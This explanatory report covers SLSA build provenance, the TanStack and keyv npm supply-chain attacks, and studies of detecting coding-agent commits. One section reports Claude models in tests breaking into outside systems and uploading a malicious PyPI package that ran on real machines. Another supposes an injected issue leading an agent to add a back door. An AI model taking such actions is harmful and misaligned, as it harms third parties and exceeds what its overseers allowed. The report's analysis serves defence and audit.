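Here the `subject` is the package file. The `buildType` specifies how a program should interpret the other fields. The `externalParameters` are the values the project supplied: the repository, the branch and the workflow (a file listing the build steps). The `resolvedDependencies` are what the build fetched, including the source commit. The `builder` is the platform, and the `invocationId` identifies one run on it.

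SLSA requires readers of provenance to check the external parameters, because the platform's users control them. Readers must also decide which signers to accept for each builder. For example, GitHub's signature is good evidence about a build on GitHub's service but not about one on Google's.

The format has no field for the source code's author. SLSA defines source as an artifact "directly authored or reviewed by persons", and doesn't trace provenance back any further. The parser fits this definition because Maya read all of it and wrote part of it. No person wrote the 25 lines of tests, so they fit only if Maya or Tom reviewed them. The provenance would list the commit the same way even if they merged the tests unread.

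### The three Build levels

| Build level | Main requirement | Difficulty of faking the provenance, according to SLSA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The build platform creates provenance | Trivial |
| 2 | A hosted platform runs the build, and generates and signs the provenance | Takes a deliberate attack, though perhaps an easy one |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Beyond most attackers |

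Level 1 mainly catches mistakes, such as a release built from the wrong commit. The build can run on Maya's laptop, and the provenance needs no signature. At level 2, the signature reveals changes made to the package after the build. It also helps against impostors, since an attacker who registers a similar package name can't produce provenance from the real repository. Level 3 protects the package during the build.

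The provenance doesn't include its level, so readers have to work it out from the `builder.id`, which should lead to the platform's documentation. The commit's hash is in `resolvedDependencies`, a field that level 2 allows the project's own build steps to fill in. An auditor who relies on the hash for attribution should therefore check the documentation to see whether the platform or the project supplied it.

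A higher level makes the link between the package and the squashed commit more reliable, but adds no information about who wrote the commit. If Maya had typed all 65 lines herself, the provenance would have the same fields, with different hashes and a different run number.

### From the package back to the agents

An auditor who wants to know whether agents wrote any of version 1.4.0 has to work backwards from the file.

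| Record | How the auditor finds it | What it shows about the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build provenance | The package file's hash | Nothing |
| Squashed commit | The commit hash in the provenance | Any trailers that Maya kept, applied to all 65 lines |
| Pull request | The hosting platform's database | That Copilot's account pushed the tests |
| Original commits | The pull request's page | Claude's trailer on the parser, and Copilot as author of the tests |
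| Session logs | A link in Copilot's commit; for the parser, Maya's laptop | The prompts and edits |

The auditor can check the first two links using hashes, without trusting the registry that supplied the file. The auditor can't check the third link this way because the squashed commit doesn't contain the original commits' hashes. From that link on, the auditor depends on GitHub's database and on Maya having kept her log. The records closest to the package are therefore the hardest to fake, but they contain the least information about the agents.

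If another company includes Maya and Tom's library in its own product, the auditor has one more step to retrace. A Build level covers a single build, not the packages that went into it. Even at level 3, a platform only has to make its best effort to list those packages, so the product's provenance might omit the library.

### Copying AI trailers into the provenance

A project can add the missing information itself. Attested Delivery's script for copying `Assisted-by` trailers into an extra field is one method. Attested Delivery's *ADR 0005* (2026), a design decision from June, describes a more detailed one. A Git hook adds trailers from a set of 18, including the AI tool, the session and the way the developer used the tool. Before signing, the release workflow copies them into the provenance:

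```
"externalParameters": {
  ...
  "ai.tool": "claude-code",
  "ai.session_id": "session_1"
}
```

As with the script, the signature shows only that the workflow copied these values from the commit, not that they are true. The document's examples also allow for only one tool and one session, but this release involved two of each.

Some of the values are estimates. The scheme gives a confidence weight of 1.00 to AI use that a tool reports, 0.50 to pasted chatbot code that someone has declared, and 0.25 to pasted code that software has only detected. Attested Delivery proposes these weights for statistics on software quality. A reader could easily mistake them for measured probabilities if they appear in a signed record.

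The hook never blocks a commit, even if it fails, and Attested Delivery accepts that trailers will be missing wherever developers haven't installed the hook. Like any trailers, they can also be lost in a squash merge.

`externalParameters` is also a poor place for this information. SLSA reserves the field for values passed to the build platform and advises verification programs to reject anything unexpected there. A strict program might refuse Maya's package because it disclosed an AI tool. An extra field elsewhere in the provenance avoids this risk. SLSA recommends naming such fields with a vendor's prefix and an underscore, as in the script's `myorg_ai_authoring`.

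SLSA requires programs to treat an empty value and a missing one as equivalent, so an empty list of AI tools can't mean that nobody used AI. A project that wants to make that claim needs an explicit value, such as "none declared".

The second rule is that deleting an extra field shouldn't turn a rejection into an acceptance. Suppose a bank rejects any package whose provenance lists an unapproved model. A supplier could get its package accepted by leaving out the model's name. The bank would do better to require a positive statement, for example that a person reviewed every change, and reject packages without one. The supplier could still lie, but would have to do so in a signed record.

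### The TanStack attack

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 npm packages from TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that this took six minutes. All 84 versions had cryptographically valid provenance.

According to SLSA's analysis, hostile code from an outsider's pull request got into cached files that TanStack's release build later reused. The code ran inside that build, took its temporary credential and used it to sign and publish packages. Their provenance correctly identified TanStack's repository, its release workflow and GitHub's build service, so a customer who checked all three would have accepted them.

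The security company StepSecurity described the provenance as "SLSA Build Level 3", and Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* repeated the claim. SLSA disputes this description. The signatures were valid, but npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2, which doesn't require isolation between builds. The attack violated three level 3 requirements: one run planted false entries in a cache that another run used, the build could access the signing credential, and an earlier run influenced a later one.

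The SLSA project has a stake in whether level 3 failed, since a failure would discredit the top level of its Build track. Its argument is still the better one. The level depends on the platform, so a valid signature can't establish it, and the requirements that the attack broke are explicit. But the argument is a little too convenient, because any platform where one build can tamper with another fails level 3 by definition, so level 3 can never be at fault for such an attack. Customers need to know beforehand whether a platform qualifies, and SLSA says that platforms should be certified regularly and publish the results.

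The dispute matters to a project choosing a remedy, because there would be little reason to move to level 3 if it had failed in this attack. If SLSA is right, a level 3 platform would have stopped the attack. On GitHub, a project can reach level 3 by calling a shared build workflow instead of writing its own. SLSA acknowledges that the project then has to trust whoever controls the shared workflow.

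StepSecurity said in the magazine's report that provenance confirms which pipeline produced a package, but not whether the pipeline was behaving as intended, and SLSA agrees.

The best warning sign was that both runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, which the provenance didn't show. In each run, a test step caught a problem after the attacker had already used the stolen credential to publish the packages. According to SLSA, an alert for packages published during failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes, but the usual verification programs don't check how a run ended.

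An independent rebuild could also have exposed it. If a build is reproducible, the same inputs always produce an identical file, so a second party can build the same commit on separate machines and compare the results. TanStack's malicious packages would not have matched a clean rebuild.

### The keyv attack

A rebuild would not have exposed the malicious release of keyv in August, because the attackers had changed the source. According to *MAL-2026-11524* (2026), an entry in OSV's public vulnerability database, they took over the maintainer's account, pushed their code to the repository and made releases through GitHub's build service. Version 6.0.0 therefore reached npm with valid, signed provenance, which "attests build integrity, not source integrity" (*MAL-2026-11524*).

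The SANS Internet Storm Center also says that the legitimate workflow built code that already contained the malware. Level 3 would have made no difference, because nothing interfered with the build.

| | TanStack, May 2026 | keyv, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the hostile code entered | The build | The source repository |
| Was the provenance valid? | Yes | Yes |
| Would level 3 isolation have stopped it? | Yes, according to SLSA | No |
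| Would a clean rebuild have differed? | Yes, if the build was reproducible | No |

The provenance was still of some use because it ties version 6.0.0 to keyv's own repository. An investigator could go straight there to look for the commit that introduced the malware. The link is also evidence against Amazon's report in the same OSV entry, which calls the release a "lookalike" of the real keyv.

Many of the people affected never chose to install keyv. According to SANS, it usually arrived as a dependency of a dependency, often through the code-checking tool ESLint. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) reports more than 1,300 malicious package versions in the wider campaign, from packages with a combined 2 billion monthly downloads.

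GitHub, which owns npm, had spent several months changing npm and its own build service to make such attacks harder. Ose and Steindler (2026) described these changes in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* a week before the keyv attack. Similar attacks continued. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten more malicious versions in late August, all with valid provenance. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reported another compromised package with valid provenance in September.

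SLSA suggests countering altered source by requiring source attestations as well as build provenance. An attacker with a stolen account would then also have to get past the project's review rules. This would help most in a project with two active maintainers, where one stolen account can't approve its own changes.

The keyv case is the closer parallel to a coding agent that makes a harmful change. If a stranger's issue tricked Tom's agent into adding a back door to the package, and Maya merged it, the build service would package the back door as it packaged the tests. The provenance would lead an investigator to the squashed commit, but the investigator would need the pull request and the session log to find out that an agent wrote the code and that the idea came from a stranger.

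### When an agent starts, changes or replaces the build

The agents discussed so far have only written source code. An agent can also take part in the release, and the provenance then depends on what the agent does.

Suppose Tom asks his cloud agent to publish version 1.4.1, and the agent starts the usual release workflow. The provenance looks the same as if Tom had started it himself. SLSA's format has no standard field for the person or program that started a build, though the `invocationId` may lead to the platform's record of the run, which might identify the account that started it.

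If the agent edits `release.yml` before the build runs, the provenance will still list the expected repository and workflow. A customer would have to read the workflow at that commit to notice the change. SLSA Build Level 3 doesn't help, because it ensures that a well-intentioned build runs securely but doesn't prevent a project from writing a bad one.

An agent can also work inside the build. Some projects might have a model update the documentation or adjust version numbers just before packaging. The package would then contain text that isn't in any commit, so `git blame` could not find it. SLSA allows a level 3 build to call outside services, so the model could run on another company's servers. Someone rebuilding the package probably couldn't reproduce it, since the model may write something different each time.

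In this case, however, provenance could record an instruction. If Tom types the prompt into a form when he starts the workflow, the prompt is an external parameter, and level 3 requires the provenance to list all external parameters. A prompt stored in the repository would be traceable through the commit instead.

Maya's local agent could skip the build service, create the package on her laptop and upload it with her registry password or token. Such a package can reach level 1 at most. The registry would record Maya's account, and the package might include uncommitted changes. SLSA suggests that registries reject uploads that don't come from the expected repository, which would block the agent's upload if Maya's registry enforced it.

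Provenance for agents might work better if people treated the agent's run as a build in its own right. SLSA defines a build as a process that turns input artifacts into output artifacts, and it counts a Git commit as an artifact. On a literal reading, Tom's agent performed a build when it turned the repository and his issue into a commit with 25 lines of tests. The existing format could describe that run:

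| Provenance field | Value for the run that wrote the tests |
|---|---|
| `subject` | The agent's commit |
| `builder.id` | The provider's cloud agent service |
| `externalParameters` | Tom's issue, as the agent received it |
| `internalParameters` | The model and its version |
| `resolvedDependencies` | The commit that the agent started from |

The provider's signature would make this record much stronger evidence than a trailer. The record would also name the model and preserve the instruction. The scheme would suit Maya's agent less well, because it runs on her laptop rather than a hosted platform, and she could change the record before anyone signed it. Even for Tom's agent, a complete list of inputs would be difficult to compile if the agent searched the web or if Maya sent it comments during the run. The squash merge would also leave the record attached to a commit outside the main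 branch, so the package's provenance would need a link to it.

### The package that a Claude model uploaded

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but they had been mistakenly connected to the internet. In one test, according to Sophos, Claude found a document telling developers to install a Python package that didn't exist on PyPI. It created an email address, registered an account and uploaded a malicious package under that name to the real PyPI registry.

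The evidence that a model had done this came from session logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the first three incidents, including the upload, by searching about 141,000 transcripts of test runs. The search missed some transcripts of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across a fourth incident in these in August, while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator.

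Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or about 2 percent, which Claude reviewed. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic could run this search because it had kept the logs and could read them. An outsider with only the package could not have repeated it.

PyPI's defences examined the package itself, so they could recognise malware without knowing who or what had made it. Simon Willison (2026) notes that automated scanners had the package removed about an hour after publication, by which time it had run on 15 real systems.

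In *Edition 14*, the journalist Hakan (2026) credits a researcher called Boyd with identifying the package as `mlflow-ui`. According to Hakan, Boyd probably wrote up the finding in early August, after Anthropic's disclosure. Build provenance would have added little to the public evidence, because the model uploaded the package directly and there was probably no hosted build to describe. Even a hosted build under a newly created account would have pointed only to that account.

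## Identifying agent commits when the labels are missing

Anthropic could search its own session logs to find out what its models had done. Researchers who study agents in public repositories don't have those logs, so they search for traces such as trailers and account names, and usually count a commit as human if they find none. Some have also trained programs to recognise agents' work from the commit itself, hoping to find unlabelled work.

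### How researchers label commits

Agents leave different traces, so large studies combine many rules. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) used 196 rules to look for 63 agents. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories and checked samples of the matches by hand. The table shows how often each kind of rule was right in that study's April 2026 data, except for the last row, which comes from 398 pull requests that Robbes and colleagues checked.

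| Rule | Example | Matches that were right | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's account or address | `devin-ai-integration[bot]` | 100% | Misses agents that commit under a developer's name |
| Signature in the message | `Co-Authored-By: Claude` | 90.5% | Misses removed trailers and counts copied ones |
| Pattern in the author's name | `(aider)` after the name | 86.8% | Some patterns also match people |
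| Configuration file | `CLAUDE.md` | 92% | Shows that someone set up an agent, not which commits it made |
| Branch name or pull request label | `codex/fix-dates` | 99.7% | Users can choose other names |

These percentages don't show how much each rule misses. In data from October 2025, Khosravani and Mockus found 28,154 commits with Claude Code's address in the author field. When they also searched commit messages, the total rose to 850,157, so the author field alone had revealed 3.3 percent of the commits they could find. They could not count commits that carried no trace of Claude Code.

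A study's choice of records can change which agent looks most popular. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) covers 932,791 pull requests by five agents, more than 800,000 of them from OpenAI's Codex and about 5,000 from Claude Code. Khosravani and Mockus counted commits instead, and found only 843 from Codex and 850,157 from Claude Code. They explain that Codex's work usually reaches the main branch through squash merges, which remove its name.

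Some projects have traces of agents in their configuration files but not in their commits. In earlier work on mining agent activity, Robbes and colleagues found that more than 40 percent of projects with traces of agents had none in their commits. The developers may have hidden the agents' work, or may have tried an agent once and left its files behind. Filenames can be misleading, though. `CONVENTIONS.md` is the recommended instruction file for the coding agent Aider, but many projects use that name for rules meant for people, so the researchers dropped it from their list.

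Some studies identify agents' pull requests by branch name. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) uses the prefixes `codex/`, `copilot/` and `cursor/` to choose repositories for three of its agents. Codex users can change the default prefix, and a developer working on database cursors might start a branch name with `cursor/` without using the agent.

Researchers also have to decide how to count mixed work. Robbes and colleagues treat a squashed commit as AI-assisted if its pull request was. Under that rule, all 65 of Maya and Tom's lines would count, including the 8 that Maya wrote. A study that used only the squashed commit's author field would count none of them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) deliberately counts trailers that people copied by hand and searches only the first 12 commits of each pull request.

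### Matching "claude", "cursor" and "codex"

The simplest rule is to search for a product's name, but Claude is also a common first name. Khosravani and Mockus checked two samples of eight commits whose author name had matched "Claude". People named Claude had written all of the commits in one sample and half of those in the other.

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, used a similar rule with much better results. They searched author and co-author fields for "claude", "cursor", "copilot" and the names of other popular agents, then checked 500 matches by hand and found no errors. Their results were probably better because they had first selected repositories containing configuration files for Claude, Cursor or Copilot, where the name "Claude" on a commit is much more likely to refer to the product.

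A check like this confirms only that the name refers to an agent, so the trailers that Visual Studio Code added by mistake would pass it.

Searching whole messages is riskier. Khosravani and Mockus found that "codex" also matched ordinary commits that mentioned repositories or data fields of that name, so they switched to exact phrases such as "Generated by Codex". But an exact phrase can be too narrow. Their first search for the agent Replit matched only four commits, and only one of those was correct. After they added another line that Replit puts in its messages, the search matched 312,705 commits.

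*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that some review comments matched the rules for several agents, usually because one agent had quoted another's trailer. This affected only 98 of about 4.1 million reviews.

### The "human" pull requests in AIDev

Many studies compare agents' pull requests with human ones from the AIDev dataset. According to *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), which introduced AIDev, the human pull requests came from the same popular repositories as the agents' and excluded any that agents created. A pull request labeled "human" is therefore one in which the dataset's rules did not identify an agent.

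Ghaleb got his figure of 5.0 percent for disclosed agent help in this group by searching the 6,618 pull requests for explicit signs of AI, such as a trailer naming a tool or a link to an agent's session. He found them in 334. He did not count ordinary co-author and sign-off trailers, which people also use for one another. Including them would have roughly tripled the figure.

The 5.0 percent is a minimum, because it includes only people who left a sign of the agent's help. Ghaleb also trained a classifier to separate agents' pull requests from human ones without using these signs. It rated 10.5 percent of the human group as more likely to be an agent's work. He treats that figure as an upper bound, but the true share could be higher, because the classifier was trained on the same doubtful human labels and could have missed agents that write like people.

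### Detecting agents after hiding their signatures

In the most thorough test so far, *Agent or Human?* (October 2026), Horikawa, Li and colleagues collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established repositories. About 5 million were human commits from before coding agents were available, which they used to see how people's habits had changed. The rest dated from June 2025 to August 2026 and included about 170,000 commits by Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google Jules. They left out Codex because the labelling rules couldn't identify its commits.

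The researchers labelled each commit using accounts and trailers. They then hid this evidence by removing attribution lines, links to tools and standard vendor text, and replacing any remaining product names with a placeholder. They trained several detectors on some repositories and tested them on others, so a detector couldn't succeed by learning patterns specific to one project.

A detector gives each commit a score, and a higher score means that the commit looks more like an agent's. The researchers used three main measures:

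- **ROC AUC** is the probability that a randomly chosen agent commit gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged commits that are agents' work. A commit is flagged if its score is above a chosen threshold.
- **Recall** is the share of all agent commits that the detector flags.

The main test used about 2.7 million commits, of which agents had made 5.9 percent. The best detector compared the words in each commit's message and code changes, giving more weight to words that are rare in other commits. It ranked commits fairly well (AUC 0.859), but it missed about half of the agents' commits (recall 0.497), and about two thirds of the commits it flagged had human labels (precision 0.332).

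### Why good ranking still gives many false alarms

Precision is low mainly because agent commits were rare. If the best detector examined 100,000 commits with the same 5.9 percent share, agents would have made 5,900 of them, and the detector would catch about 2,930. It would also flag 6.3 percent of the 94,100 commits labeled human, or about 5,900. These false positives outnumber the correct detections because there are so many more human commits than agent commits.

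If *s* is the agents' share, *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of human commits wrongly flagged, then

precision = *s* × *r* / (*s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *f*)

With equal numbers of agent and human commits, the same detector would look much better.

| | Agents made 5.9% | Agents made 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Agent commits | 5,900 | 50,000 |
| Agent commits flagged | 2,930 | 24,850 |
| Human-labelled commits | 94,100 | 50,000 |
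| Human-labelled commits flagged | 5,900 | 3,130 |
| Precision | 0.33 | 0.89 |

Precision measured on a balanced sample is therefore a poor guide to precision in a project where agents make few commits. Horikawa and colleagues trained a detector on commits from June 2025 and tested it, unchanged, on commits from the following months. As Claude Code's share of the test commits rose from 0.3 to 10.8 percent, the detector's precision for Claude Code rose from 0.028 to 0.320, although it ranked commits no better than before.

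Some of the 5,900 false alarms may be correct detections, because the researchers labelled agent commits as human if the agent left no trace. If this were true of a fifth of the false alarms, the true precision would be about 0.47 instead of 0.33, but nobody knows the real proportion. The agent labels can also be wrong, so Horikawa and colleagues don't say whether the labelling errors make their detectors look better or worse overall. They plan to inspect the highest-scoring commits labelled human by hand.

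Hiding the labels on test commits is an imperfect substitute for studying developers who never added them, because the test commits came from developers who had left the agent's signature in place. Someone who wants to conceal an agent may also rewrite the commit message it wrote, which would make the commit harder to detect.

### What the detectors rely on

The detectors respond mostly to the length of an agent's commit messages. Horikawa and colleagues calculated the median length of Claude Code's messages in each repository, and the typical median was 73 words, compared with 10 for human commits in the same repositories and period.

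One detector used 32 measurements of the commit message and code, and reached an AUC of 0.792. Without the message measurements, its AUC fell to 0.645. A much simpler detector used only the number of words in the message, lines changed and files changed. It reached 0.789, so the other measurements added almost nothing.

The researchers then paired each agent commit with a human one from the same repository, month and programming language, and with a similar number of message words, changed lines and changed files. For Claude Code, the AUC of the detector with 32 measurements fell from 0.786 to 0.543, only slightly better than guessing. Copilot's commits were easier to recognise, with an AUC of 0.692.

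So the detector had mostly learned that Claude Code writes long messages, a habit that is easy to change. Maya could ask her agent to keep its messages under ten words. In the running example, the agent's message without the trailer is just "Add date parser", so a detector would probably classify the commit as hers. If she wrote 70 words about two-digit years for her own commit, a detector might attribute it to the agent.

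The code itself contains much weaker clues. The word-based detector scored 0.716 when given only the code changes. Its score fell to 0.533 for Claude Code and 0.545 for Copilot among commits of similar size.

A more capable model didn't solve the problem. Horikawa and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol 16 labelled examples and asked it to score 4,000 commits. Without special training, it reached an AUC of 0.802, about the same as the detector with 32 measurements on those commits. But at the real share of agent commits, its precision would have been only 0.143.

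Human commits are also becoming more like agents' commits. People's messages have grown longer since 2021, and their commits now change more lines per file. A detector reached an AUC of 0.841 when its human examples predated coding agents, compared with 0.792 when it used later examples. A test that uses older commits as its human examples will therefore make detection look easier than it now is.

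### New agents and later months

In practice, a detector will also encounter agents that weren't in its training data. To test this, Horikawa and colleagues left out one agent at a time, along with every repository where it appeared. When Claude Code was left out, the detector with 32 measurements reached an AUC of 0.702, while the word-based detector, which had been the best overall, reached only 0.524. The word-based detector had evidently learned the vocabulary of particular agents instead of anything common to all of them.

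The researchers had to set the threshold using the agents they already knew, which made the results even worse. At that threshold, the detector with 32 measurements caught 0.5 percent of Claude Code's commits, or about 700 out of 141,034. AUCs were higher for Cursor, Devin and Jules, at 0.893 or above, but these agents had few commits in the data. Even for Jules, with the highest AUC (0.921), only about 2 percent of the flagged commits were its own.

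Detection performance also varied from month to month. A detector trained on data from June 2025 reached an AUC of 0.83 for Copilot that July, fell to 0.61 by May 2026 and recovered to 0.78 in August, with no change to the detector. The most likely cause is a change in the commit text. Copilot often starts a pull request with a commit called "Initial plan", and some squash merges copy that line into the final message. The share of Copilot's messages containing it fell from 26.3 percent in February to 8.8 percent in April, then recovered.

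A company that used this detector to track Copilot would have seen Copilot use appear to fall that spring, even if its developers were using Copilot as much as before. Retraining doesn't reliably prevent this. Training on another 13 months of commits improved the results for Claude Code, but not clearly for Copilot.

### Why studies of pull requests report higher scores

Two studies of pull requests report much better results. Ghaleb's AgenTag, from August 2026, achieved an F1 score of 0.89 in separating agents' pull requests from human ones, and 0.96 in identifying which agent had made a pull request. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, January 2026) had reported 0.97 on the identification task.

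F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score for agent commits works out at about 0.40 for Horikawa and colleagues' best detector. They also report a "weighted" F1 of 0.919 for the same detector, which averages the scores for agent and human commits according to how common each is. But a program that labelled every commit human would score about 0.91 on this measure, so an F1 score means little unless the reader knows how the researchers calculated it and how common agent commits were.

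AgenTag has an easier task partly because a pull request contains more text than a single commit, with a title, a description and often several commits. AgenTag scored 0.85 using only the title and description, and about 0.77 using only commit messages. The second score is close to the 0.78 that the best detector of Horikawa and colleagues reached on a balanced sample of single commits, so the two studies' results are closer than their headline figures.

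AgenTag's score of 0.89 was also measured on equal numbers of agent and human pull requests. Suppose it detects 89 percent of agents' pull requests and wrongly flags 11 percent of human ones, which would be consistent with that score. If agents made 5.9 percent of 100,000 pull requests, AgenTag would flag about 5,250 correctly and 10,350 wrongly. Its precision would be about 0.34, almost the same as the commit detector's, though it would detect many more of the agents' contributions.

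AgenTag's human examples also came from more popular repositories than its agent examples, so it could have scored well by learning differences between projects. When Ghaleb used repositories of similar popularity, the score was 0.86. It was 0.81 in a stricter test that used only titles and descriptions and kept training and test repositories separate.

Identifying which agent wrote a change is a different problem from detecting whether an agent wrote it. In the January study, every pull request came from one of five known agents, and the program had to choose among them. Given a pull request that Maya wrote entirely by hand, it would still name one of the five, because "human" wasn't a possible answer. Ghaleb concludes that the method makes it possible to detect agent code that people submit as their own, but leaves testing this on real examples to future work.

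The January score also depends heavily on Codex, which made 65 percent of the pull requests and was easy to recognise. The program correctly identified only 57 percent of the pull requests from Claude Code.

Trailers can make an agent look easier to recognise than it is. AIDev identifies Claude Code's pull requests by their trailer, so a classifier that can see the trailer has access to the label. AgenTag's F1 for Claude Code fell from 0.72 to 0.45 when this kind of text was removed. Trailers can also affect measurements that seem to measure style. Before Ghaleb removed trailers, 55 percent of Copilot's commit messages had several lines, compared with 2 percent afterwards. The share of multi-line messages had been the most important measurement in the January study, so some of that study's accuracy may have come from trailers.

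### How much agent work goes unlabelled?

Detectors can't yet show how many unlabeled commits agents wrote. In principle, a researcher could count the commits a detector flags and correct the total using its error rates. But those rates vary by agent and month, and researchers have measured them only on commits that originally had labels.

*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence that commits labelled human may include agent work. It covers about 12,800 projects created after August 2025. At least 72 percent of them showed signs of agents, compared with 26 percent of older projects. The median commit labelled human added 29 lines in the new projects, compared with 10 in the older ones.

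Robbes and colleagues consider it implausible that people suddenly became so productive, and suspect that agents made many of these commits without a label. They may well be right, but new projects also need a lot of new code, while work on older ones often involves small corrections. Comparing the new projects with ones that were equally young before coding agents existed would help separate the two explanations. The researchers call for further study before anyone relies on their explanation.

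### Choosing what to review

A detector can still be useful when false alarms do little harm. Suppose a security team can examine 1,000 of 100,000 commits. If it picks them at random, about 59 will be agents' work. If it picks those that the detector with 32 measurements scores highest, about 316 will be, according to the results of Horikawa and colleagues. The team would still miss about 95 percent of the agents' commits, so it couldn't assume that humans wrote the rest.

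Researchers can also use a classifier's scores to find doubtful labels to check by hand. Among the pull requests labeled "human" in Ghaleb's data, 5 percent contained an explicit sign of AI. Among those his classifier scored above 0.9 for AI authorship, the share was 39 percent.

A detector's score is not good enough evidence to accuse a contributor of hiding AI use. If agents were as common as in the October study, about two thirds of the accusations based on the best detector would be against people whose commits showed no sign of an agent. Some of them might have used one, but the score wouldn't show which. People who write long, well-organised messages would be at particular risk of being wrongly accused.

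Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute of this kind. The maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, saying it was probably AI-generated. None of its commits named an agent, and the contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but nothing in the repository could show who was right. A high detection score would have added little, because the size of the change had already made it suspicious.
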